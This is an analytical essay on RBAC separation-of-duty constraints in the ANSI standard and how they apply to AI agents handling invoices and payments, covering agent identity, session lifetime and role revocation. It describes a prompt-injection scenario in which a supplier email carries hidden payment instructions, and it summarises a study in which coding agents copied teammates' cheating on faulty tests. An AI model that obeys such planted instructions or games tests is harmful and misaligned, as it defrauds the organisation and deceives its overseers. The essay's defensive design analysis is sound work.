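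Ruth's active role set is {Payables Manager}. That role isn't in the DSD constraint, so the count from the constrained set is zero. If Ruth can use everything her role inherits, she can enter an invoice and release the payment without switching roles, whereas Dana had to drop one role before activating the other.

The DSD formula, unlike the static one, has no version for hierarchies. According to Annex A.5, the DSD component has no options and depends only on core RBAC, which implies that a hierarchy makes no difference to it.

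The administrator can't close the gap by adding Payables Manager to the constrained set. Ruth's count would rise from zero to one, but n must be at least 2, so no DSD constraint can forbid a single active role. A static constraint on Invoice Clerk and Payment Approver with n = 2 would stop Ruth from holding the senior role, but it would also stop Dana from holding both junior roles, which would make the DSD constraint redundant.

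Whether Ruth can really use both sets of permissions depends on what inheritance means, and Li, Byun and Bertino found three possible meanings in the standard. In Ruth's case they are as follows:

- **User inheritance:** anyone authorised for the senior role is also authorised for the junior ones. Ruth may activate Invoice Clerk by itself, although the administrator never assigned it to her.
- **Permission inheritance:** the senior role has the permissions of the junior ones. Ruth can enter an invoice with only Payables Manager active.
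- **Activation inheritance:** activating the senior role also activates the junior ones. When Ruth switches on Payables Manager, Invoice Clerk and Payment Approver join her active role set.

User inheritance lets Ruth choose the weaker role when the task needs no more. With either of the others, she can do her job without knowing how the administrator divided the permissions among junior roles.

The trouble for DSD comes from permission inheritance without activation inheritance. Ruth then has the use of the two junior roles, but neither is active, so neither counts. Li and colleagues give a version with two senior roles. Suppose the office had an Invoice Lead above Invoice Clerk and a Payment Lead above Payment Approver. A user could activate both leads and combine the permissions of the two exclusive roles without activating either of them. (Here the administrator could at least add the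 leads to the constrained set, since there are two of them to count.)

Li and colleagues infer that the standard adopts this weak combination. Annex A.2.2 lets each implementation decide whether activating a role also activates the roles it inherits, but they point out that AddActiveRole adds only the role named in the call, and the DSD test counts only the roles in the session. They suggest applying user and permission inheritance everywhere, and adding activation inheritance wherever a session can have several active roles.

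Ahn and Sandhu had already avoided the problem in 1999. Both of their forms of DSD count a session's active roles and every role those roles inherit. Ruth would have three roles under that count, two of them from the constrained set, so the system would refuse her session.

### The proposers' reply

In *RBAC Standard Rationale*, Ferraiolo, Kuhn and Sandhu objected that the analysis behind this suggestion was incomplete, because it separated user inheritance from permission inheritance, which the standard treats as one idea, and considered only one way to separate them. They also thought a hierarchy with different meanings in different circumstances would complicate the model and confuse practitioners. In their experience, users of the standard had more trouble constructing roles and hierarchies in the first place.

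The simplicity objection to the proposal has merit, but it is weaker than it looks for products that follow the standard. Li and colleagues would vary the meaning of inheritance only between systems that allow several active roles in a session and systems that allow one. Core RBAC requires systems to allow several, so all three kinds of inheritance would always apply in a conforming product.

In their reply, Ferraiolo, Kuhn and Sandhu also rejected as incorrect Li and colleagues' statement that, under activation inheritance alone, a user could not activate the junior role directly. They argued that the standard allows a user to activate the junior role without the senior one, and declared the rest of the discussion "moot". They are right about the standard, but it allows direct activation because it also has user inheritance. The statement was about a hypothetical system with only activation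 inheritance.

More importantly, the correction doesn't affect Ruth's case, which depends on activating the senior role without the junior ones. The reply discusses only the reverse. Ferraiolo, Kuhn and Sandhu never mention the way to get around DSD, so that criticism remains unanswered.

Neither side mentioned that clause 6.2.1.2 redefines CreateSession and AddActiveRole for hierarchies but leaves CheckAccess as it was in core RBAC. CheckAccess still returns true only if PA pairs the permission with an active role. PA pairs the permission to enter invoices with Invoice Clerk, not with Payables Manager. On a literal reading, CheckAccess would return false for Ruth until she activated Invoice Clerk, and DSD would then count that role.

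This literal reading closes the gap, but it conflicts with clause 5.2, under which a senior role has all the permissions of its juniors. A programmer could reasonably follow either clause. What happens to Ruth therefore depends on how a product resolves inherited permissions:

| How the product treats inherited roles | Ruth activates Payables Manager | What she can do in that session |
|---|---|---|
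| CheckAccess uses only permissions given directly to active roles | Succeeds | Neither duty, until she activates a junior role; DSD allows one at a time |
| CheckAccess also uses inherited permissions | Succeeds | Both duties at once |
| Activation extends to the inherited roles, and the DSD test counts them | Refused | One duty at a time, by activating a junior role instead |

In the last row, Ruth can hold the Payables Manager role but never activate it, because it combines two duties that the constraint is meant to keep apart. The product must also test the whole enlarged set of roles, including the junior ones, before it activates any of them. The formal condition in AddActiveRole covers only the roles already active and the one named in the call, so a programmer who copied it and then activated the junior roles would create the violation that the test was meant to catch.

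Li and colleagues mention another remedy, which Sandhu had suggested earlier. It uses two hierarchies, one for the permissions a role inherits and one for the roles its members may activate. Payables Manager could then be senior to both junior roles in the activation hierarchy only. Ruth could activate either junior role, but Payables Manager itself would not inherit the permissions of either. The model would be more complicated, and the administrator would have two hierarchies to maintain.

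### Why the standard includes DSD

ANSI gives reasons for DSD that hold even if it can't stop a determined thief. One is least privilege, the principle that each user and program should work with no more privileges than the job requires. Under DSD, a user's permissions change with the role they are performing. Li, Tripunitara and Bizri consider least privilege the real motive for such constraints. If Dana is entering invoices and selects "release all" by mistake, CheckAccess returns false and no money leaves the account. The same happens if a faulty program running in her session makes the request, as long as the program doesn't switch roles itself.

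ANSI connects this with what it calls "timely revocation of trust", meaning that permissions should not last longer than the duty that requires them. It adds that revoking permissions dynamically can be complex without DSD, and that people had generally ignored the issue for expediency. DSD helps only partly, because it sets no time limit and doesn't deactivate roles. If Dana has no invoices to enter, she can leave Payment Approver active all week, and she has to give it up only when she wants the conflicting role.

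The remaining reason is flexibility. ANSI acknowledges that a static constraint could also separate the cashier from the supervisor, but considers DSD generally more flexible for the enterprise. Suppose Priya becomes a second Invoice Clerk. On most days Dana can approve what Priya enters. When Priya is on holiday, Dana can enter invoices instead and leave the approvals to Ruth. With a static constraint on the two roles, the administrator would have to swap Dana's role when the holiday starts and swap it back when it ends. With DSD, Dana makes the switch herself, but the office has to trust her not to approve her own invoices.

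## Deciding who the user is when an agent acts

Within a week, one run of the payables agent did work from all four roles. Whether that violated the static constraint depends on whose roles the system counted. The static check (SSD) counts roles per user, while the dynamic check (DSD) counts them per session, and each session belongs to one user. Neither count is very informative until the office decides who the user is.

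### What the standard leaves open

ANSI INCITS 359 limits users to human beings, and the only reason it gives is simplicity. Clauses 4 and 5.1 both state that the concept can extend to machines, networks or "intelligent autonomous agents". An office that makes its agent a user is therefore extending the standard in a way the standard already describes as possible.

The functions in clause 6 would not prevent adding an agent as a user. AddUser takes a name and requires only that the name is not already in USERS. The call AddUser(Payables Agent) succeeds, and AssignUser, CreateSession and the SSD test then handle the agent the same way they handle Dana.

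The same text supports the opposite choice, which is to treat whoever started the agent as the user. Clause 4 defines an operation as an executable program that performs some function for the user, and on that reading the agent is only a complicated program.

### Three ways to record an agent

The office could run the agent as a program inside a person's session. When Dana asks it to correct a supplier's bank details, it works with her active roles and never appears in USERS. SSD needs no change, because the agent cannot use a role that Dana does not hold, and Dana and all the agents she starts count as one user. This arrangement weakens accountability, because the log records every tool call under Dana's name. An auditor cannot tell whether she changed the bank details herself or the agent changed them after misreading an email. Dana could therefore blame the agent for her own fraud, or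 be blamed for an agent's error that she never saw.

Alternatively, the agent can be a user with its own roles and sessions. The log then separates the agent's actions from Dana's but may not show who asked the agent to act. Nobody can discipline an agent or recover $4,800 from it, so an investigation that ends at the agent's name has not found anyone responsible. SSD counts the agent's roles separately from everyone else's, so the agent can do things for Dana that she isn't authorized to do.

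In the confused deputy problem, an intermediary uses its own authority for someone who lacks it. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) link the problem's return to how agents divide up a request. A person asks for the task, the agent chooses the action, other software may hold the credentials, and a separate service receives the call. They argue that every consequential action should be traceable to a human, stay within what that person delegated, and remain open to challenge afterwards. In a review of 89 sources, they found that few documented deployments reliably meet all three conditions.

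The remaining choice is to record both the agent and the requester, the person the agent acts for. *Decentralized Granular Access Control for Agentic AI Systems in Critical Infrastructure* (Malik, Jayasinghe and colleagues, 2026) describes a version that runs at Microsoft. Each request carries a token from the person, the agent's own identity, and details of the context, such as the incident that prompted the work. The system allows only what the person's permissions, the agent's role and the context all permit.

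For separation of duty, the overlap between the agent's roles and the user's matters more than recording both names. Suppose the agent holds the Payment Approver role and Dana does not. If she asks it to release a payment, the system refuses because the two have no role in common. A system that recorded both names but checked only the agent's roles would log the unauthorized payment without preventing it.

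Malik and colleagues report no unauthorised changes in eight months with more than 20 agents, and say that the system detected 47 attempts to gain extra privileges and blocked them all. The double identity probably doesn't explain the whole result, because the platform also barred agents from changing core services or network devices directly, and made them pass such changes to workflows that people had written and tested in advance. The design also requires the person to have an active session, so an agent waiting overnight for a supplier's answer could lose its authority when Omar logs out.

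| How the office records the agent | Whose roles SSD counts | Whose name the log contains | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| As a program in Dana's session | Dana's | Dana's | An auditor cannot tell her actions from the agent's |
| As a user with its own roles | The agent's, apart from Dana's | The agent's | Dana can borrow roles she does not hold |
| With its requester, allowing only what both may do | Dana's and the agent's, each separately | Both | The requester's authority must still be current |

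The standard has no place for the second name, since session_users(s) returns one user. A product that records both names has to add its own field. Doing so is probably worthwhile for any agent that acts on request. An agent that starts by itself every night has no requester, so the office would have to make it a user and name a person who is responsible for it.

NIST has not settled who the user is when an agent acts. In February, its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) issued a draft concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents* reports that the NCCoE asks how organisations should identify, authenticate and control agents that act with limited supervision. The draft drew more than 600 formal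 responses, according to the summary of a November conference session by one of the draft's authors (Galluzzo (2026), *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*).

NCCoE's page for the *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* project still lists it as soliciting comments. NCCoE has released a summary of the responses and plans to publish further resources as they are ready, without a fixed comment period. Fisher and Booth, who helped write the draft, have also written posts for NIST's cybersecurity blog. *Back to the Future* (Fisher, 2026), published in August, discusses the need for a strong identity foundation, and *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) followed in October. For now, an office has to decide for itself who the user is and record that decision.

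### Dana and the agent she controls

Suppose the office makes the agent a user and reassigns the roles. Dana holds Vendor Editor and Invoice Clerk, the agent holds Payment Approver, and Omar holds Bank Reconciler. Dana writes the agent's instructions and decides when it runs. The constraint covers all four roles with n = 3.

| Who | Roles from the set | Count | Result with n = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
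| Dana | Vendor Editor, Invoice Clerk | 2 | Passes |
| The agent | Payment Approver | 1 | Passes |
| Dana and the agent together | Vendor Editor, Invoice Clerk, Payment Approver | 3 | Would fail, but the standard has no such test |

Dana adds her shell company to the vendor file, enters the $4,800 invoice and tells the agent to release any payments that are due. She has again carried out the theft without involving another person, and every SSD constraint is satisfied.

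Like Omar, the agent might question a cleaning company with no history. But Dana can write in the agent's instructions that the company is genuine, or that invoices under $5,000 don't need to be questioned. The office gave payments to someone else so that she could not decide how her invoices are handled.

A stricter constraint does not help. With n = 2, filling the four roles takes four users, and Dana and three agents count as four. The minimum staffing that Li, Tripunitara and Bizri derived, m/(n − 1), is a minimum number of entries in USERS, which equaled the number of people only while every user was human.

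The repair is to count an agent's roles together with those of the person who controls it. Let agents(p) be the agents that person p controls. The short form of the SSD formula then becomes:

|(assigned_roles(p) ∪ ⋃ assigned_roles(a)) ∩ rs| < n, for every person p, taken over every a in agents(p)

The system counts the roles in the constrained set that the person or any of their agents holds, and requires the total to be less than n. Dana's total is three, so the system would refuse to assign Payment Approver to her agent. A role that both of them hold counts once, so she could share her Invoice Clerk role with the agent and stay at two. In an office with a role hierarchy, the count should include inherited roles too.

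The standard includes none of this, so the office has to add it. AssignUser must test the combined total whenever a person or an agent gains a role, and the system must also test it whenever an agent is transferred to another person. Suppose Omar controls the agent with the Payment Approver role and goes on leave. Transferring that agent to Dana would bring her combined total to three without a call to AssignUser.

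Limiting each request to what the requester is allowed to do blocks the direct version of this theft but not an indirect one. If a colleague who is allowed to approve payments asks the agent to release everything due, the request is valid, but Dana's standing instructions still determine how the agent treats her invoice. Counting by controlling person also covers this case.

This approach requires someone to keep a register of who controls each agent, because an RBAC system cannot work that out from UA. A workable definition of control is the ability to change the agent's instructions, choose its tasks or use its credentials without anyone else's agreement. By that definition, a technician who maintains all the office's agents may exceed the limit without handling an invoice. The office can avoid this by requiring a second person to approve each change to an agent's instructions, though this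 takes up that person's time.

Agents also can no longer make up for missing staff. With n = 3, a person and all their agents can together cover at most two of the four roles, so the office needs at least two people however many agents it runs. The constraint would have no purpose if Dana could run the office alone with software she controls, though managers who bought agents to save on staff may dislike the requirement.

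### Whether two agents on one model are two parties

Suppose Dana controls an agent that enters invoices, and Omar controls one that approves payments. Each person is within the limit, but both agents run on the same language model.

Dana and Omar can give their agents different instructions, the nearest equivalent to the divergent interests that ANSI looked for in people. But the agents' skills and blind spots come largely from the model they share. If that model tends to accept a certain kind of forged invoice, the second agent may also approve one that the first missed.

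*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) measured how much two reviews overlap. One model wrote 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, each with five planted errors, and then that model and three others reviewed them in separate sessions. Two sessions with the same model shared 52% to 62% of their findings, while two sessions with different models shared 37% to 46%. Together, one review by the original model and one by a different model found 56.7% of the planted errors, compared with 42.7% for two reviews by the original model.

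That favours a second model, but two reviews by the strongest outside model did about as well as the mixed pair, with no significant difference. The gain may come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one. Song also could not check the records of the same-model reviews against raw output.

Other research suggests that switching models may not help much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same one of the three wrong answers about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did more accurate models from different companies.

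Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found the same pattern among models that judge which of two responses is better. Their three judges, GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, were right on 91% to 93% of 400 test pairs. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 means identical errors. A standard formula converts k judges with average correlation ρ into an equivalent number of independent ones:

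k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) = 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56) ≈ 1.4

Three judges from three companies gave about as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges would. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. Among the six leading models in the study, pairs from different companies were about as correlated (0.42) as pairs of Google's Gemini models (0.40). Pairing a leading model with a smaller open one lowered the correlation to 0.07, but the five smaller models averaged only 66% accuracy, so an office that gets a more independent checker this way has to accept a much less accurate one.

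People are not fully independent either. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the same formula to nine models from seven families that judged how short texts relate. On three datasets, the nine models amounted to 2.2 to 2.5 independent votes, while the corresponding figures for human annotators were 4.0 to 5.8. On one dataset, all nine models were wrong on the same 51 of 1,000 questions, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors had been independent.

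However, *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) reports that the errors of three leading models from different companies overlapped by only 16.1% on research tasks and 20.6% on coding tasks. These figures are hard to compare with a correlation, because the overlap expected by chance depends on how often each model errs. If overlap means shared errors as a proportion of all errors made by either model, two independent models would overlap by about 5% if each failed on 10% of cases, and by about 18% if each failed on 30%.

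In a test closer to office work, *Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows* (2026) used Claude Sonnet 5.5 to replace the model that checked two agents' actions, and found no benefit. One of the agents had run on the same model as its old checker. High-severity errors rose by an estimated 2.1 percentage points (interval −4.3 to 8.4), and the new checker blocked about half as many actions. The interval does not rule out a modest improvement.

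Shared errors are a problem even when agents never communicate. When agents can read each other's work, they can also copy each other's misconduct. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents on programming problems. Each problem had a faulty test that correct code could not pass, and the instructions forbade bypassing it. Of the agents that saw only honest work in their team's shared record, 4% cheated, compared with 94% of those that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted.

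In one of these experiments, which resembles the case of Dana's and Omar's agents, a reviewer on the same model as the workers accepted or rejected each submission. It approved only 1 of 172 cheating submissions, so a second agent on the same model can be a good check when the rule is explicit and the violation is visible in the work. But the record still showed the cheats, nearly always labelled as rejected, and 59 of the 172 workers that then saw one cheated themselves.

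Vaid used a single model in 14 of the 17 experiments and did not compare single-model teams with mixed ones, so the results do not show how much a shared model contributes to the copying. A shared model is not the only cause, since some models resisted. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. All the tasks were programming problems, so the results may not apply to invoices. Still, an office has good reason to keep its approving agent from seeing any shared record of other agents' accepted work.

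When two agents on the same model check each other's judgement, they count as more than one party but less than two. Switching one of them to a different model will often help, but the office has to measure how much on its own invoices. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends auditing which agents share a base model and considering a change, especially where a model evaluates or verifies something. A person should make the final check on large payments.

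### What separate permissions still achieve

Despite this evidence, separate agents can limit harm even if their judgement is identical. *L3M* (2026), which describes a system for running agents, gives an example in which one agent builds a program but cannot run it, and another runs the program but cannot change it. The second agent receives the program by digest, a short code computed from the program's exact contents. Neither agent can complete a harmful action alone, whatever model they use.

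The payables office could divide its work in the same way. Suppose a supplier's email contains hidden instructions for any agent that reads it to pay a new account. Dana's agent reads the mailbox, so the instructions may take it over, but that agent cannot release payments. Omar's agent can release them, but it never opens the mailbox. The attacker can get a false invoice into the ledger but receives no money unless the approval also fails.

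It could fail if the hidden text is passed on in the invoice's description field, because another agent running the same model may well respond to it the same way. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends a fixed format for every handover between agents. Here that could mean passing on only the supplier number, amount, date and account number. Malik and colleagues say their design does not fully solve the problems that arise when one agent's output becomes another's input.

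Giving each agent separate permissions and data limits the damage a single compromised agent can do, which is reason enough to divide the roles. It does not help when both agents are working normally and accept a forged invoice as genuine.

### Choosing between the two checks

The flexibility that ANSI claims for DSD matters much less when the users are agents. An office can't easily hire another employee like Dana to cover Priya's holiday, but it can create a second agent with one call to AddUser and one to AssignUser.

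The office can set up an invoice agent and a payment agent, each with one role, instead of one agent that holds both Invoice Clerk and Payment Approver under a DSD constraint. A static constraint on the two roles with n = 2 then prevents either agent from being assigned both. This is stronger in practice because a single agent under DSD can switch roles within a second. With two agents, only an administrator could try to give the invoice agent the Payment Approver role, and the static constraint would block the attempt. An attacker who takes over the invoice agent also gets only one role, whereas an attacker who takes over the single agent could use both in turn.

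The saving depends on the agents actually being separate. If they share credentials or a memory file, they are effectively one agent with two names. They also need different controllers, because a person who controlled both would be counted as holding both roles, which reaches the constraint's limit of two. Agent identities are easy to create, which makes SSD easier both to use and to evade. If roles were not also counted by controlling person, an office could satisfy almost any constraint by adding agents.

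A static constraint applies to every entry in USERS, so this one would also stop Dana from holding both roles, which she did after her swap with Omar. If the office wants to let people hold both, it can leave the standard's constraint at n = 3 and add its own rule that each agent receives only one role.

When an agent works as a program in a person's session, SSD counts only that person's roles. Dana may legitimately hold both roles, so adding a second agent would make no difference. DSD is still useful because it can keep the two roles from being active together while the agent runs. The protection this gives depends on whether the agent can switch roles itself and how long the session lasts.

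## Setting where a session starts and ends for a long-running agent

Dynamic separation of duty (DSD) counts the roles active in one session, so its effect depends on where each session starts and ends. People mostly start and end sessions by habit. Dana logs in every morning and logs out every evening, so a role she activated on Monday is no longer active on Tuesday. An agent working under her name has no such routine, and the standard doesn't limit how long its session can stay open.

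### What the standard needs from a session

In ANSI's 2004 text, clauses 5.1 and 6.1.2 give a session five features:

- an identifier, which the underlying system generates
- one owner, who is a user
- an active role set, which the owner can change during the session
- a creation, through CreateSession, which checks that the owner holds the initial roles
- a deletion, through DeleteSession, which removes the session and its active roles from the system's records

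None of these features involves time. A session may stay open for three minutes or three weeks, and the system only has to look up the owner's roles again if someone activates another role. The office therefore has to choose the session's boundary itself. The table compares five possible boundaries.

| Candidate | Identifier | One owner | Active role set | Creation | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
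| Conversation | Yes | Only if one person writes in it | Office must add it | First message | Often never |
| Process | Yes | Yes, an account on the machine | Office must add it | Program starts | Program stops, for any reason |
| Access token's lifetime | Usually | Yes | Yes, but usually fixed | Issue | Expiry |
| Run | Yes | Only if one person gives it work | Office must add it | Task starts | Task finishes |
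| Task step | Office must add it | Yes | Office must add it | Office must define it | Office must define it |

A conversation is the easiest of these for people to recognise, but it may never end. Slack relies on the agent to mark a conversation as closed. Its one-hour timeout applies only to the "processing" status, and the agent's software can restart that timer any number of times. If a session lasts as long as its conversation, an agent that decides when the conversation closes can keep its roles indefinitely.

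A process, meaning one running copy of a program, can by contrast end too soon to define a session. A crash or a security patch may stop it while the agent is halfway through an invoice, and the work then continues in a new process. Tying the session to the machine would be worse, because the session would have no single owner. According to *Instances*, a guide from the cloud provider Amazon Web Services, several agents can share one machine, each with its own credentials.

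An access token is data that a program presents to a service to prove what it may do. In theory, a token's lifetime is the best match for a session, because a token names its holder, lists permissions and expires. The HashiCorp tutorial *Secure agent permissions with Vault* recommends tokens that last minutes instead of days or weeks and carry limits for one session. But a token's contents usually stay fixed, so an agent that switches roles has to get a second token while the first still works. For a few minutes, it could hold one token for Invoice Clerk and another for Payment Approver. If the system treats each token as a session, each session has only one role and the system detects no conflict, as when Dana opened two windows.

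Automatic token renewal weakens the session boundary further. A 50-hour run with 15-minute tokens uses 200 of them, and if the system doesn't look up the agent's current roles at each renewal, the last token will still carry the roles from the first.

A run has a clear start and finish, and an administrator can connect it to a task. However, it includes every pause, and it may do work for both Dana and Omar, even though a session can have only one owner.

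That leaves the task step, which here means a stretch of work that needs the same roles, for the same person, throughout. It fits the standard well because neither the owner nor the roles change. Its weakness is that an office has to build software that recognises when "enter invoices" ends and "release payments" begins, then closes one session and opens the next. The agent should not do this itself, because an agent that can call CreateSession at any time also chooses which of Dana's roles it uses.

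### What agent platforms call a session

AWS, Anthropic and OpenAI all host agents in what they call sessions, and none of them means quite what ANSI does.

AWS launched its hosting service, Bedrock AgentCore, with sessions that run on small virtual machines lasting up to eight hours. In August, InfoQ (2026) reported a second option that allows up to 14 days. Both limits apply to the machine, and a session can outlast it. By default, a machine stops after 15 minutes idle or eight hours in total, and the session can then continue on a new one (AWS, *Configure Amazon Bedrock AgentCore lifecycle settings*). A stopped session remains valid until the customer deletes the runtime, the deployed agent it belongs to (AWS, *Use isolated sessions for agents*). Under the 14-day option, too, a new request with the old session identifier starts another machine and reattaches the stored disks.

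The customer's application supplies that identifier, and AWS does not enforce any link between a session and a user. An AWS session therefore has an owner in ANSI's sense only if the customer's software records one and checks it.

Anthropic's *Start a session* defines a session as an agent instance within an environment, with a conversation history that carries over between interactions. The developer can give the session something closer to an owner by attaching a vault, which holds one person's credentials. A session goes idle when it completes its work. According to Anthropic's *Session operations*, it ends when someone archives or deletes it, or after an unrecoverable error.

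OpenAI's *Agents API* calls a session a "durable instance of an agent". The agent works in turns, and a message to an idle session starts a new turn. Cancelling a turn stops the current work but leaves the session open, so a turn matches a task step more closely than a session does. OpenAI's guide to managing sessions gives no maximum lifetime and leaves the application to delete sessions it no longer needs.

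The rest of this section uses "platform session" for the vendors' version of a session and "session" for the standard's. A platform session mainly preserves memory and files, so developers have good reason to keep it open. A session holds a user's active roles, which should stay active only as long as the work requires them. An office can therefore keep an agent's platform session open for three days while the access control system opens and closes several sessions.

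### Three days with one session or several

Suppose the agent works as a program under Dana's name. She holds the Invoice Clerk and Payment Approver roles, and the DSD constraint prevents them from being active together. On Monday she asks the agent to enter 200 invoices and then, on Wednesday, to release payments for invoices that Priya entered. On Tuesday the administrator gives all invoice entry to Priya and removes Invoice Clerk from Dana. The system lets open sessions keep a removed role until they end.

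| Time | What happens | Active roles: one session for the run | Active roles: a new session per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 09:00 | The agent starts entering invoices | {Invoice Clerk} | {Invoice Clerk} |
| Monday 17:00 | It has entered 199 and asks a supplier about the last one | {Invoice Clerk} | No session |
| Tuesday 10:00 | The administrator removes Invoice Clerk from Dana | {Invoice Clerk} | No session |
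| Tuesday 15:00 | The supplier answers, and the agent tries to enter the invoice | {Invoice Clerk}; the entry succeeds | CreateSession refuses the role |
| Wednesday 09:00 | The agent starts releasing payments | {Payment Approver}, after a switch | {Payment Approver} |
| Wednesday 11:00 | The run ends | No session | No session |

With one session, the Invoice Clerk role stays active for 48 hours, although the agent needs it for only a little over eight. The agent also enters an invoice five hours after Dana lost the right to do so. With a session per step, the role is active for eight hours, and Tuesday's attempt to enter the invoice fails because CreateSession looks up Dana's current roles.

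On Tuesday afternoon, AssignedRoles(Dana) returns only Payment Approver, so an administrator who checked nothing else would think the change was complete. Calling SessionRoles on the long session would still return Invoice Clerk, but Annex A makes that function optional. The standard also has no function that lists open sessions, so the administrator would already need to know the session's identifier. On Wednesday, SessionRoles would return Payment Approver without showing the earlier role.

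With a session per step, a log of session requests contains one successful request for each role and the refusal in between. This is a more useful record, although each entry needs an extra field for the run, or nobody can tell that the three belong together. (Separate sessions still would not stop the agent from entering an invoice in one and paying it in the next.)

The platforms' own screens only partly fill the gap. OpenAI's *Observability and usage* describes a dashboard where an administrator can search for a session by its identifier and inspect its turns, tool calls and sub-agents. Anthropic's *List Sessions* offers filters for status, creation time, deployment and memory store. These help an administrator see what an agent did, but on Tuesday the office needed to know which sessions still had Invoice Clerk active, and it should log that itself.

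### When a user loses a role during a run

The product's implementation of DeassignUser (clause 6.1.1) determined what happened to the long session on Tuesday. An implementation can wait for the session to end, end it, or inactivate the role. The choice hardly matters for someone who logs out every day, but in a long run it determines how long a removed role keeps working. On a platform where one machine can run for 14 days, that could be two weeks.

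Waiting also breaks the rule that a session's owner must hold every role active in the session. Dana's session broke it for 23 hours, from Tuesday at 10:00 until the agent switched roles on Wednesday. CheckAccess did not detect the problem because it never reads the user assignments (UA).

Ending the session restores the rule at once, and it is the only option in the function's formal definition. But the agent may be partway through entering an invoice, and whoever restarts the run has to find out which steps it completed. Inactivating the role is usually better. Dana's agent could not enter the last invoice, as intended, but could still release the payments on Wednesday.

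If Dana leaves the company, the administrator calls DeleteUser. For any sessions Dana still has open, the standard mentions only waiting for them to finish or forcing them to end. An office with long-running agents should require forcing them to end, because an agent could otherwise go on releasing payments for someone who no longer works there.

If a product keeps a session open after its user loses a role, an administrator can still cut off access in an emergency by using RevokePermission to remove a permission from the role. CheckAccess reads the permission assignments (PA) on every call, so the change takes effect immediately, even in open sessions. But it affects everyone with the role, so revoking invoice entry from Invoice Clerk to stop Dana's agent would also stop Priya.

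The agent platform may be a poor place to enforce the removal of a role. Anthropic lets a developer change a session's tools only while the session is idle, so a busy agent has to be interrupted first. An interrupt does not end open workflows, and the update fails until they end. The documentation advises waiting or sending a message asking the agent to stop them. That is reasonable for routine maintenance, but removing a role should not depend on the agent's cooperation, so the payment system itself should refuse any call that requires the removed role.

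Code and settings can be out of date, just as roles can. On AWS, a machine that is already running keeps the version of the agent's code it started with. On OpenAI, updates to a saved agent apply only to new sessions. If the office adds "never pay an account changed within the last week" to the agent's saved instructions on Tuesday, a session started on Monday will continue without that rule.

### When an open session blocks a new constraint

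A long session can also delay a new DSD constraint that has nothing to do with the session's owner, because CreateDsdSet succeeds only if every open session already satisfies the constraint. Suppose the office has no DSD constraint yet, and an agent starts a three-day run on Monday morning with Invoice Clerk and Payment Approver both active. That afternoon an auditor points out the risk, and the administrator tries to create the Enter and Pay constraint, but CreateDsdSet fails because the agent's open session violates it.

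The system rejects the call because one session has two roles from the set active, and it would reject it again on Tuesday. Until the call succeeds, the constraint applies to nobody, so other users can open new sessions with both roles active, and each of those will also block the next attempt. If the office starts a similar three-day run every two days, at least one is always in progress and the call can never succeed.

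Clause 6.4.1.1 puts the same condition on AddDsdRoleMember, which adds a role to a constraint, and on SetDsdSetCardinality, which an administrator might use to lower n. DeleteDsdSet has no such condition, so the office can remove a DSD constraint immediately but may have to wait days to introduce one.

The administrator can get around this if the product ends sessions or inactivates roles after DeassignUser:

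1. Remove Payment Approver from the users who also hold Invoice Clerk, which clears it from their open sessions.
2. Call CreateDsdSet, which now succeeds.
3. Assign Payment Approver to those users again.

This interrupts everyone who was approving payments, so it's best done in the evening. If the product waits for sessions to end, the administrator has to find and close them instead, and no standard function lists them. The obstacle is smaller with a session per step, because each session lasts only as long as its step and few steps need both roles.

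### What survives a role change

When Dana stops being an Invoice Clerk, she still remembers the invoices. An agent also remembers what it saw in an earlier role, but more of its memory is stored where an administrator can reach it. Under the standard, a new session resets only the active role set. A new platform session clears more, depending on how the designer set it up.

| What survives | Does a new session under the standard clear it? | Does a new platform session clear it? |
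|---|---|---|
| The model's context | No | Yes, unless the designer continues an old conversation |
| Stored memory | No | No, unless the designer detaches or empties it |
| Cached data | No | Usually, if each session has its own disk |
| Issued tokens | No | Only if the designer revokes them |
| Scheduled jobs | No | No, until someone cancels them |

The model's context, which is the text it works from, including instructions, earlier messages and tool results, matters most for separation of duty. If the agent reads an email with a hidden payment instruction as Invoice Clerk and then becomes Payment Approver with the same context, the instruction is still there when it decides what to release. The DSD constraint has separated the permissions, but the same manipulated text influences both decisions. Long runs do not reliably remove such text. OpenAI's system summarises previous work to save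 space, and a summary could retain the instruction.

To prevent this, the designer can start a new platform session whenever the agent moves to a conflicting role and pass only fixed fields between the sessions, as between two separate agents. The agent then also loses useful knowledge, such as why the supplier took a day to answer, but for payments the separation is probably worth that loss.

An agent can save information in a memory store for later use. Anthropic treats memory stores as independent resources, so deleting a session does not delete them. An agent that attaches the same store in both roles can save notes in one role and read them in the other.

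Cached data includes downloaded files and copies of records. By default, AWS discards the small virtual machine's disk when the machine stops, but AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Runtime now supports managed session storage* (2026) describes an option that lets a designer keep up to 1 GB of files for 14 days of idle time. If the agent saved the supplier list on Monday, it could still read the copy the following week without a CheckAccess call, because the copy is outside the payables system.

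A token may outlast the role that justified it. Anthropic's *Authenticate with vaults* describes a good precaution: the agent receives only a placeholder, and the platform inserts the real secret as the request leaves. But if the agent's software exchanges the secret for a temporary token, the agent receives that token in readable form, and deleting the original credential will not necessarily cancel the token.

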